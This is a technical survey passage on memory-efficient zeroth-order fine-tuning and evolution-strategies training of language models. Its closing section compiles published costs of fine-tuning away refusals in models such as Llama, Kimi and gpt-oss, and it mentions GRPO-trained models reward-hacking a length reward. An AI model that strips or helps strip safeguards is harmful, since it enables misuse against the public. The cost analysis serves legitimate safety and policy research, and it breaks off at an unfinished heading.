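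The best comparison of accuracy uses the 13-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 training examples per task. MeZO came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning or did better on seven of 11 tasks. On the other four, it fell short by 3.3 to 14.3 points. These results take the best of three versions of MeZO for each task: training all the weights, training LoRA adapters, and training a prefix, a short set of extra vectors added at each layer. If only the version that trains all the weights is counted, MeZO matches or comes within a point of full fine-tuning on six tasks instead of seven. On two of the seven, full fine-tuning had left the model less accurate than it was before any training, so MeZO's lead there partly reflects a poor baseline.

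In nine of the tasks, the model chose among fixed answers, and in the other two it answered questions about a passage. None tested long, open-ended replies, so the results are weak evidence about training a general assistant.

MeZO ran for 20,000 steps on these models and Adam for 625. On RoBERTa-large, MeZO took 100,000 steps and Adam 1,000. Malladi and colleagues tried several ways to get more out of each forward pass. Averaging the estimate over several random vectors gave marginal gains at best for the same total number of passes. A version that needed only one new forward pass per step also did worse than the two-sided estimate for the same total number of passes. Its accuracy at sorting questions by topic was 73.0%, compared with 92.7% for the two-sided estimate.

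### Fewer GPU-hours despite more arithmetic

Each MeZO step on OPT ran two forward passes on each of 16 examples, while each Adam step ran one forward and one backward pass on each of eight. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, MeZO used the equivalent of 640,000 single-example forward passes in total and Adam used the equivalent of 15,000, a ratio of about 43. In *Fine-Tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculated a similar ratio for models of seven to eight billion parameters, with MeZO using about 46 times as many arithmetic operations as fine-tuning with backpropagation.

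Even so, Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO needed only half as many GPU-hours as Adam for the 30-billion-parameter model. Multiplying their measured time per step by the number of steps and GPUs shows how the comparison changes with size:

| OPT model | MeZO: GPUs | MeZO: GPU-hours | Adam: GPUs | Adam: GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1 | 7.8 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 13 billion | 1 | 15 | 4 | 9.5 |
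| 30 billion | 1 | 33 | 8 | 63 |

When both methods fit on one GPU, MeZO used about 34 times as many GPU-hours. Its advantage in GPU-hours at 30 billion parameters comes from the way full fine-tuning ran on eight GPUs, which had to exchange weights and gradients at every step. Each Adam step took 45.6 seconds. Eight A100s running at their top 16-bit speed could do the calculations for such a step in well under a second, so communication and other overheads must have taken nearly all the time. Malladi and colleagues say that the advantage depends heavily on the implementation and is not inherent in the algorithm. Someone who had the eight GPUs would also have finished sooner with Adam, in about eight hours instead of 33.

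QLoRA also avoids communication between GPUs, and Dettmers and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 33-billion-parameter chatbot in less than 12 hours on a consumer GPU. MeZO took almost three times as long to fine-tune a model of similar size on a much more expensive GPU, though the tasks and hardware differ too much for an exact comparison.

### How much memory MeZO saves compared with LoRA

Malladi and colleagues' best-known figure is a 12-fold memory saving, from 316 GB for full fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter model with Adam to 26 GB with MeZO. This probably overstates the difference. In all their multi-GPU runs with backpropagation, recorded memory was within 3% of the GPUs' total capacity (316 GB out of 320 GB, for example), so the software may have been reserving memory it did not need. They also did not use gradient checkpointing, which would have reduced the memory used for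 activations.

More importantly, few people who are short of memory would choose full fine-tuning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse MeZO*, compared MeZO with LoRA on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters. They trained on six language-understanding tasks and measured memory with one example at a time:

| LLaMA-7B | Average memory | Range across tasks | Average accuracy |
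|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 60.1% |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 128.2 GB | 114.7–158.6 GB | 82.9% |
| LoRA | 22.4 GB | 15.7–34.2 GB | 82.3% |
| MeZO | 14.6 GB | 14.6 GB | 76.6% |
| Sparse MeZO | 14.6 GB | 14.6 GB | 80.3% |

On average, LoRA needed about 1.5 times as much memory as MeZO. The gap was only 1.1 GB on the task with the shortest texts, but on the task with the longest passages LoRA needed 2.3 times as much, because its stored activations grow with text length. Larger batches also widen the gap. With batches of 16, Malladi and colleagues found that backpropagation on RoBERTa-large took 24 GB beyond the weights, while MeZO took 0.3 GB. A LoRA user can reduce this difference by checkpointing or by processing examples one at a time and adding up their gradients, both of which add less time than MeZO's extra steps.

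MeZO used less memory but was on average 5.7 points less accurate than LoRA. Liu and colleagues investigated why it learns so slowly and found that a MeZO step reduced the loss on the examples used for that step about 90% of the time, but reduced the loss on 16 other examples from the same task only about half the time. Progress must therefore come from a slight tendency in the right direction that adds up over thousands of steps. Doubling MeZO's step size made training diverge, although backpropagation worked well with the larger step.

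Liu and colleagues also found that the noise did more damage when it changed large weights. Their method, Sparse MeZO, changes only the smaller weights in each layer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 70% accuracy in about 5,000 steps, while MeZO took 17,500. It closed roughly two-thirds of the accuracy gap between MeZO and LoRA without using more memory than MeZO.

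These comparisons all use 16-bit weights. QLoRA, which compresses the weights, needs only about 40 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, while MeZO in its original form needs 140 GB. MeZO can use less memory than QLoRA only if it also works on compressed weights.

### Zeroth-order training on quantised weights

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, which is a problem for a method based on small random changes. In *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2025) explain that rounding wipes out small changes, so the two losses come out the same, while changes large enough to survive rounding make training unstable.

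Shang and colleagues' method, QZO, avoids the problem by applying MeZO's procedure to the quantised model's scales and leaving the 4-bit integers unchanged. Each block of weights has a scale, which is multiplied by the stored integers to recover the weights. With a scale of 0.02, the integers 3 and −5 stand for 0.06 and −0.10. Raising the scale to 0.021 turns them into 0.063 and −0.105. With one scale per 128 weights, QZO trains about 50 million numbers in a model of seven billion parameters. It can enlarge or shrink all the weights in a block together but cannot change the proportions between them.

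On three models with seven to eight billion parameters, QZO used between 4.8 and 6.3 GB of memory, about a third as much as MeZO. Its average accuracy over five tasks was 2.5 points higher than MeZO's for Llama-2-7B, but 2.0 points lower for OPT-6.7B and 5.6 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B. Shang and colleagues also report using more than 18 times less memory than full 16-bit fine-tuning with a version of Adam. QLoRA's memory use is much closer to QZO's, because both methods have to store the 4-bit weights, which take up about 5 GB for a model of this size. QZO can therefore save little more than the memory QLoRA uses for activations.

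Shang and colleagues also compressed Llama-2-13B to 2 bits per weight and trained it in 5.78 GB of memory. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.6% to 80.5%, but two of the other four tasks improved by less than two points, so memory was no longer the main limitation at that level of compression.

*QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead rounds the random vector z itself to a few bits. It uses stochastic rounding, which rounds 0.3 up to 1 with a probability of 30% and down to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.3. But SPSA uses z twice, to perturb the weights and to update them, so its estimate depends on products of z's entries. If both steps use the same rounded z, the square of an entry of 0.3 becomes 1 or 0 and averages 0.3, when it should be 0.09. *QuZO* therefore rounds z twice independently and uses one version for the perturbation and the other for the update, so the product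 averages 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

With Llama-2-7B, Zhou and colleagues' method needed 3.7 to 4.5 GB of memory at 4 bits and 7.2 to 8.2 GB at 8 bits. Training all the weights by plain gradient descent at the same precision took 1.4 to 2.9 times as much. For a 4-bit model with 1.3 billion parameters, they report a 5.5-fold memory saving over QLoRA. The weights of a model that small take up less than 1 GB at 4 bits, so activations can make up most of the total, and the ratio would probably be lower for a large model. Zhou and colleagues had not yet built a full training system that ran on low-precision arithmetic.

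Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning method, a version of ZeroQAT, compresses and freezes most of the model. It trains only two of the matrices in each attention block, keeping them at full precision so that small changes to them aren't lost. With the other weights at 2 bits, fine-tuning OPT-13B took 6.8 GB of memory. The model's accuracy on film reviews was 89.4%, two points below zeroth-order training at full precision. In the same test, QuZO reached 59.6%, barely above the model's 58.8% before fine-tuning.

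Tan and colleagues emphasise that ZeroQAT can train a 13-billion-parameter model on an 8 GB graphics card. Their measurements show that EfficientQAT, which uses backpropagation, also fits when it processes one example at a time, using 7.3 GB. With 16 examples at a time, EfficientQAT needed 17.2 GB, while ZeroQAT stayed at 6.8 GB. ZeroQAT's steps were also about twice as fast, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more of them.

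They also fine-tuned OPT-6.7B on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone with 16 GB of memory. This used 6.4 GB, while zeroth-order training at 16 bits ran out of memory. They report a fine-tuning latency of 29.1 seconds, presumably per step. At that rate, the 20,000 steps used in the original MeZO experiments would take almost a week.

### Keeping the weights outside the GPU

Zeroth-order methods also work well with offloading. In *ZO2*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter OPT model with only 18 GB of GPU memory. They kept the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and sent them to the GPU one block of layers at a time.

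Backpropagation would need each block twice per step, with the activations stored in between. A zeroth-order step makes two forward passes through the blocks in the same order, so Wang and colleagues' system loads each block once and runs it with both sets of perturbed weights before moving on. This halves the number of transfers and doubles the GPU's work during each one, which leaves more time to load the next block.

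Splitting the passes this way complicates the use of seeds. The slope is available only after both passes reach the end of the network, and by then the earlier blocks have left the GPU. To avoid an extra round of transfers, the system combines the updates with later forward passes. It also tracks the state of the random number generator so that each block's update uses the same random numbers as its perturbation. The result is mathematically the same as ordinary zeroth-order training, and Wang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy.

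They also report almost no slowdown, but only relative to zeroth-order training without offloading, which is already slow. The weights of OPT-175B take up 350 GB at 16 bits. Transferring them at 26 GB per second takes more than 13 seconds per step, so 20,000 steps would take at least three days unless the system compressed the weights further for the transfer.

The 18 GB figure also excludes ordinary memory, which must hold all the weights. Zeroth-order training needs much less of this memory than full fine-tuning with offloading. At 12 bytes per parameter, Yuan and colleagues' system would need 2.1 TB for OPT-175B, six times as much as the weights alone. The advantage over an offloaded adapter is much smaller, because an adapter adds only a few gigabytes to the frozen weights. Wang and colleagues compare the GPU memory used by Adam, plain gradient descent and MeZO, all of which train every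 weight, but they do not include LoRA.

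## How evolution strategies train large models from rewards alone

MeZO usually trains on the loss, which requires a correct answer for every example, whereas evolution strategies (ES) need only a score for each output. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) recounts that the original 1965 version compared a single altered copy with its parent and kept the better one. Modern versions score many altered copies of a model and shift the original weights towards the copies that did well.

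### One iteration with four copies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use a simple form of the method. Each iteration draws N random vectors ε₁ … ε_N, each with one entry per weight, and tests a copy of the model at θ + σεₙ, where σ sets the size of the noise. Copy n earns a reward Rₙ. The software standardises the rewards and updates the weights:

Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

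θ_new = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

where α sets the step size. Suppose a model has two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and the reward is the number of correct answers to 20 arithmetic questions. With σ = 0.2, four copies might do as follows:

| Copy | Random vector ε | Weights tested | Correct answers | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.7, −0.1) | 17 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | (0.4, 0) | 11 | 0.2 |
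| 3 | (0.5, −1.5) | (0.6, −0.5) | 9 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (0.3, −0.2) | 3 | −1.4 |

The mean reward is 10 and the standard deviation is 5. The products of Z and ε add up to 1.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 1.4 = 2.6 for the first weight and 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.2 for the second. Dividing by four and multiplying by α = 0.1 gives changes of 0.065 and 0.03, so the new weights are 0.565 and −0.17. Copy 4 raises the first weight as much as copy 1 does, because it scored poorly with a lower value of that weight. The software then discards all four copies and starts again from the new weights.

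Even if the original model had answered 18 questions correctly, more than any of the copies, the update would be the same, because it depends only on how the copies compare with each other. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* reports this in training runs on Sudoku and arithmetic with seven-billion-parameter models. The altered copies did worse than their parent for nearly the whole run, while the parent kept improving.

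ES can also learn from scores that only mark an output right or wrong. Such a score has no useful gradient for a single model, but its average over many randomly altered copies of a model changes smoothly as the original model's weights change. ES adjusts those weights to increase the average.

### Scoring whole answers on many machines

MeZO is a similar method that tests one random direction per step. The main practical difference is that in ES each copy of the model writes complete answers, which a program then checks, so nobody has to write example solutions or decide which part of an answer deserved the credit.

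Reinforcement learning can also train a model from rewards alone, so it is the natural comparison for evolution strategies (ES). The usual method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then uses backpropagation to make the better answers more probable. The answers vary because the model samples tokens at random, whereas ES creates variety by randomly changing the weights. Qiu and colleagues had each altered copy of the model always pick its most probable token, so differences in score came only from the weights.

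ES also needs very little communication between machines. Each machine holds the model, receives a random seed, uses it to regenerate the noise, and sends back one number. With 30 copies, the machines exchange a few hundred bytes per iteration. Training a seven-billion-parameter model by backpropagation on several machines can require exchanging 14 GB of gradients at every step. Slow connections therefore matter much less for ES, though the whole model must still fit on each machine or tightly connected group of machines.

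### Thirty copies and an arithmetic game

Until 2025, researchers had mostly applied ES to networks of at most a few million parameters, with populations of a thousand or more. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at the company Cognizant, first released their results in September 2025. They trained all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters, using a population of 30. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They trained the models on 200 such problems and tested them on 2,000 others.

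Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run in the first version of the paper. A revision in February 2026 added GRPO runs with a more widely used software library, including a variant called Dr. GRPO:

| Model | Before training | GRPO, original software | GRPO or Dr. GRPO, newer software | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
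| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 54.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

ES's lead on the 3B model fell from 28 points to about 17, and its lead on the smallest model nearly vanished. Reinforcement learning had appeared to fail on the smallest model because of a software problem. The revised abstract no longer lists sample efficiency among the advantages of ES. The newer GRPO runs seem to have used the library's default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap further.

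Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, give good reason to suspect so. They ran the same ES code on Llama-3.2-1B and got 15.2% on Countdown, close to Qiu and colleagues' figure, but their GRPO run reached 37.6%. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO scored 56.4% and ES 53.0%. On three sets of mathematics problems, ES scored within about four points of GRPO for both models and beat it once. ES evidently works at this scale, but whether it beats reinforcement learning depends on whose GRPO results it is compared with.

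Qiu and colleagues' own results also suggest that ES and reinforcement learning perform about equally well on harder mathematics. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, ES raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, depending on which saved version of the model the team tested. Three published models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. The team chose its saved versions partly by their scores on the test problems, which slightly inflates the ES results.

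Another experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter model on two questions and rewarded it only for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes earned the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a penalty for differing from the original model. Models trained with ES never did this, even without the penalty. The reward also varied much less between repeated runs with ES than with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is less prone to this problem because a trick raises the average reward only if it works across many models with slightly different weights.

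### How many copies a large model needs

A population of 30 gives 30 directions to explore in a space with billions of dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is enough because fine-tuning depends on relatively few independent directions, much as Malladi and colleagues argued for MeZO. Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller populations (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

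Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved capable models of up to seven billion parameters using a population of two and right-or-wrong rewards. They had to switch off reward standardisation because training collapsed or got worse with it on. The formula above suggests why. With two copies, the standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, so the two values of Z are always +1 and −1. A copy that answers one more question correctly out of 200 then moves the weights as far as one that answers 100 more. With larger populations, it seems better to keep standardisation on, since Ba and colleagues call it a key ingredient.

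### EGGROLL and low-rank noise

Large populations are hard to run efficiently on a GPU. A GPU is efficient when it fetches a weight from memory once and uses it for many texts, but if every copy of the model has its own weights, the GPU has to fetch or generate a full set for each one. Ordinary ES avoids this inefficiency by running hundreds of questions through each copy, which keeps populations small.

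Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved the problem with a method called EGGROLL, which borrows its structure from LoRA. EGGROLL builds the noise for a weight matrix W from two thin random matrices, A and B, of rank r. For an input x, a copy's layer computes

(W + σABᵀ/√r) x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx)

The software can compute the products with W for all the copies together, as in ordinary use, and then add a small correction for each copy. At rank 1, a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns needs 16,384 random numbers per copy instead of 67 million. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, training ran about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES and reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training.

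The resulting update adds up the noise from all the copies, so 1,024 copies with rank-1 noise can produce an update of rank 1,024. The update therefore need not be low-rank, unlike a LoRA adapter.

Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. In a Countdown run on one GPU, 1,024 answers could be generated in parallel with EGGROLL, compared with 64 with GRPO. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV-7, whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. Most open-weight models are transformers, which use more memory with every token they generate, so fewer answers would fit on the GPU at once.

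The team also proved that the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For three billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.00002, whereas Qiu and colleagues used a σ of 0.001. The theorem describes a limit and sets no exact cut-off for σ, so it doesn't show how closely ES follows the gradient in practice.

Kaya and Hashemi (September 2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under a simple model of the reward, the rank-1 shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimated update for a matrix 4,096 wide. They also constructed an artificial case in which rank-1 noise pushes the weights away from a local optimum. This distortion disappears when the reward is quadratic in the weights, and otherwise shrinks as the noise gets smaller or its rank rises.

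Their analysis led to LOO-ROLL, a version of EGGROLL that tests each direction once instead of twice. EGGROLL tests each direction forwards and backwards and uses the difference, while LOO-ROLL compares a single result with the average of the other copies. In the four-copy example, the other three average 7.67 correct answers, so copy 1 scores 17 − 7.67 = 9.33. LOO-ROLL can cover twice as many directions with the same number of tests, which halved the error of the estimate in transformer layers. Malladi and colleagues had found one-sided estimates worse for MeZO, but MeZO tests one direction at a time and so has no other copies to compare with.

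Kaya and Hashemi ran LOO-ROLL and EGGROLL for equal time in 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 settings (nine after a correction for multiple tests) and significantly worse in none. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 7.9 points higher than EGGROLL on GSM8K's school-level problems and 8.1 points higher on MATH-500. These gains over EGGROLL don't show that ES has overtaken reinforcement learning.

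### The computing bill

ES saves memory but requires the model to generate a very large number of answers. In the Countdown experiments, 30 copies of the model each answered 200 problems in each of 500 iterations, for a total of three million answers, or 15,000 per problem. If a problem and its answer average 500 tokens, the run processes 1.5 billion tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a three-billion-parameter model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Where suitable written examples exist, supervised fine-tuning on ten million tokens of them would take about a fiftieth as many.

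ES seems to need less arithmetic per answer than GRPO. Both methods write answers, but GRPO then runs a forward and a backward pass over them to compute gradients. Ba and colleagues equalised the arithmetic by giving ES 32 copies for every eight GRPO answers per question, so one GRPO answer takes about as much arithmetic as four from ES. Qiu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of answers, which by Ba and colleagues' accounting allowed GRPO roughly four times as much arithmetic. However, arithmetic is a poor guide to running time, because writing text one token at a time leaves much of a GPU's computing power idle.

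### Whether ES erases earlier abilities

Researchers disagree most sharply about what the model loses during training. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. With ES, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level.

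They blame the size and spread of the changes. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO had changed around 95% of the weights by less than 0.000001 each, whereas ES had changed most of them by more than that.

The update rule causes much of that movement, whatever the task. Each iteration shifts a typical weight at random by about α/√N, which is 0.00009 with the settings Qiu and colleagues used for Countdown. Because random shifts partly cancel, 500 iterations move the weight about √500, or 22, times as far as one does, which is roughly 0.002. Qiu and colleagues noticed that the changes in most of their models looked almost exactly like a random walk. Their conference poster lists the effect of such walks and overcoming forgetting as further work.

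Random movement harms a model only if it changes what the model computes. Ba and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, found that a small set of the larger changes accounted for the gains on the training task and that most of the rest had little effect. With suitable settings, the models in their runs largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 problems. In that earlier work, HellaSwag scores kept falling after Countdown scores had levelled off, which fits either explanation. Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting on one small model with one test, so the evidence for a general defect in ES is weak.

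In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (May 2026), Kajetan Schweighofer of Cognizant and colleagues proposed a remedy called anchored weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Anchored weight decay pulls the weights back towards their values in the original model, so that random drift levels off instead of building up. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), which Schweighofer co-wrote, cites the earlier paper for the finding that ES changes a model's outputs on the training task less than reinforcement learning does. That finding is encouraging, but it covers only the training task, whereas forgetting concerns all the others.

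ES seems to preserve more of a model's different ways of solving a problem than reinforcement learning does. Hayes and colleagues compared the two on mathematics with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, allowing several attempts per problem. On school-level problems, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. As attempts increased, models trained with reinforcement learning eventually did worse than even the original Qwen2.5 models. Ba and colleagues saw the same pattern, with GRPO improving single-attempt results more than ES did.

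Forgetting matters for misuse because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost its general ability can give little help. If someone used ES to change a model's safety behaviour, a multiple-choice test of everyday scenes would not establish that the model could still do difficult work. Forgetting could also weaken refusal, since refusal is itself learned in earlier training. Qiu and colleagues instead suggest that models trained with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, which they infer from the experiment on short answers.

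## What removing safety training has cost in measured cases

Since 2023, researchers have published what it costs to remove refusals, mostly with ordinary first-order fine-tuning using adapters. These prices are the baseline for judging whether zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies make removal cheaper.

### Published prices from 2023 to 2026

Qi and colleagues reported the lowest cost in 2023. They paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its hosted service, and the model then answered nearly any harmful request. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites this result to argue that restricting open weights would leave the same weakness in every closed model that customers can fine-tune. However, the host of a closed model keeps the altered weights.

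Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) report the best-known figure for an open-weight model in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They spent less than $200 and used one GPU. Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. The chat version refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before the fine-tuning and five afterwards, while its scores on two tests of general ability each rose by a point.

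In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reported much lower costs for Meta's next generation of models. Removing safety training from Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes on one A100 and cost less than $2.50. For Llama 3 8B, it took five minutes and cost less than $0.50, or half an hour on a free cloud GPU.

Kimi K2.5, a far larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) reports that its refusals on standard tests fell from 100% to 5% after less than $500 of spending and about ten hours of expert work.

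| Year | Model and parameters | Hardware | Money and time | Harmful requests | General ability (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, size undisclosed | OpenAI's servers | under $0.20 | answered nearly all | – |
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | one GPU | under $200 | refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% | 62% before, 63% after |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | one A100 | under $0.50, 5 minutes | answers on chemical and biological topics rose from 4% to 96% | 58% before, 57% after |
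| 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | one A100 | under $2.50, 45 minutes | answers on chemical and biological topics rose from 7% to 96% | 72% before, 74% after |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | – | under $500, about 10 expert hours | refusals fell from 100% to 5% | – |

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (October 2026) reported that weakening refusals cost about $25 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and $9 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, including training data.

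Newer safety training has not reliably made removal harder. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models from four families with their predecessors and found no uniform increase in the difficulty of abliteration, an informal name for removing refusals by editing the weights directly instead of training them. The study used one GPU per model.

Some recent models barely refuse requests at all. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's next model helped British and American government testers with offensive cyber operations. Someone who wanted that kind of help would not have had to spend anything on removing safeguards.

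### What a price includes and leaves out

Lermen and colleagues' $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023 covered GPU rental and generating training data. Volkov's $2.50 in 2024 covered only GPU time, because the data already existed from earlier projects, including theirs, so the 80-fold difference is not a like-for-like drop in price. Data can cost more than training. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, it accounted for $16 of the $25 spent on Gemma and $5 of the $9 spent on gpt-oss.

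People tend to drop these distinctions when they repeat the numbers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, base part of their case for restricting the most capable models on the 2023 figures, and describe the $200 as the cost of compute alone. They argue that a safety test of a released model reveals little about altered copies of it, and that argument would hold even if the cost were ten times higher.

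Volkov also estimates that the GPU time needed to remove refusals from a model of a given ability fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Much of that decline comes from models getting smaller; Llama 3 8B, for example, scores about the same on MMLU as the original 65-billion-parameter Llama. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from a general fine-tuning run on a 7-billion-parameter model that didn't involve removing refusals. The downward trend is believable, but its size is uncertain.

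None of the dollar figures include wages. At an assumed $100 an hour, the ten hours of expert work on Kimi K2.5 would cost $1,000, twice the $500 limit on the other spending. Checking the result also takes labour. In one test, Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 of the altered model's answers, because software that searches for stock refusal phrases can miss refusals that are worded differently.

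Automation has removed much of this labour for common models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on Hugging Face by the company 10a Labs, reports that removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals until a tool released in November 2025 automated the process. People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Ten hours of expert work is probably a better estimate for a first attempt on a very large or unusual model than for repeating a known method.

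Published prices may also leave out failed attempts. Twenty failures would cost $50 at $2.50 a run but $10,000 at $500 a run, and the larger sum might deter an individual but not an organisation. Researchers often measure a safeguard's resistance in training steps, which are a poor guide to the cost of removing it. Casper and colleagues warn that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of further training, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

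The largest omission is the cost of using the altered model. Volkov's price for the 70-billion-parameter model implies a GPU rental rate of at most $3.33 an hour. At that rate, renting the GPU for a day costs about $80, or 32 times as much as removing the refusals. Larger models need far more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights are a 1.56 TB download, according to Callahan. The weights alone would fill the memory of eleven H200s.

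Commercial hosts can spread such hardware over many customers and charge much less. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) quotes cost estimates from the UK government's AI Security Institute for a test in which models attack a simulated computer network. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's closed Opus models. The institute did not run the open models through those developers' services, so its real costs may have differed. Someone running an altered model privately would also pay for the hours when the hardware sits idle.

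*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which analyses the economics of finding software flaws with AI, similarly argues that legitimate users of open weights replace a host's fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. If a cheaper model produces more false leads, the extra checking can cost more than the model saved. A criminal who relies on a model's answers also has to check them, and may lack the expertise to do so.

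### Why the price has not followed model size

With the same method and hardware, cost rises with model size. Llama 3 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as the 8B version, and Volkov needed nine times as long to alter it. This pattern doesn't hold across studies. Kimi K2.5 is about 14 times as large as Llama 2 70B, but the spending limit was only two and a half times as high. Gpt-oss-120b is almost four times as large as Gemma 4 31B but cost about a third as much to alter.

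Part of the explanation is that many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Engineers call them mixture-of-experts models. They contain many parallel blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small component selects a few of these for each token. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, and gpt-oss-120b uses about five billion of its 117 billion, while Gemma 4 31B uses all of them. The arithmetic in full fine-tuning is roughly

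operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

and an adapter reduces this by about a third. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on one million tokens of customer letters. For a conventional model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. For Kimi K2.5 it gives 1.9 × 10¹⁷, less than half as many, although the model is 14 times as large.

The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on its total number of parameters, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take 500 GB, while 70 billion take 35 GB. Someone altering the larger model therefore has to rent several GPUs instead of one, or move data in and out of GPU memory and wait longer. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. To fine-tune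 the largest model on their eight H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each, they had to store it at 8 bits per weight.

Other costs hardly depend on model size. A set of training examples costs the same for any model, and so does most of an expert's time. Larger models need not require more training either, since only one general behaviour has to change. Morris and colleagues' work on mathematics even suggests that larger models need fewer trained parameters to change their behaviour.

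Comparisons across studies also mix the effect of model size with that of time, because people usually altered the larger models later, with faster software. Volkov found that then-new methods cut computing time by a further factor of three to five, and predicted that cost would fall by another factor of two to ten during 2025.

Pretraining a model takes far more computation than removing its refusals. Volkov estimates that pretraining the 65-billion-parameter Llama took more than 100 years of GPU time. Altering a model of about that size took 45 minutes, less than a millionth as long. Pretraining on more text widens this gap because it adds to the developer's computation without making refusals take longer to remove.

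### Whether fewer refusals mean more help
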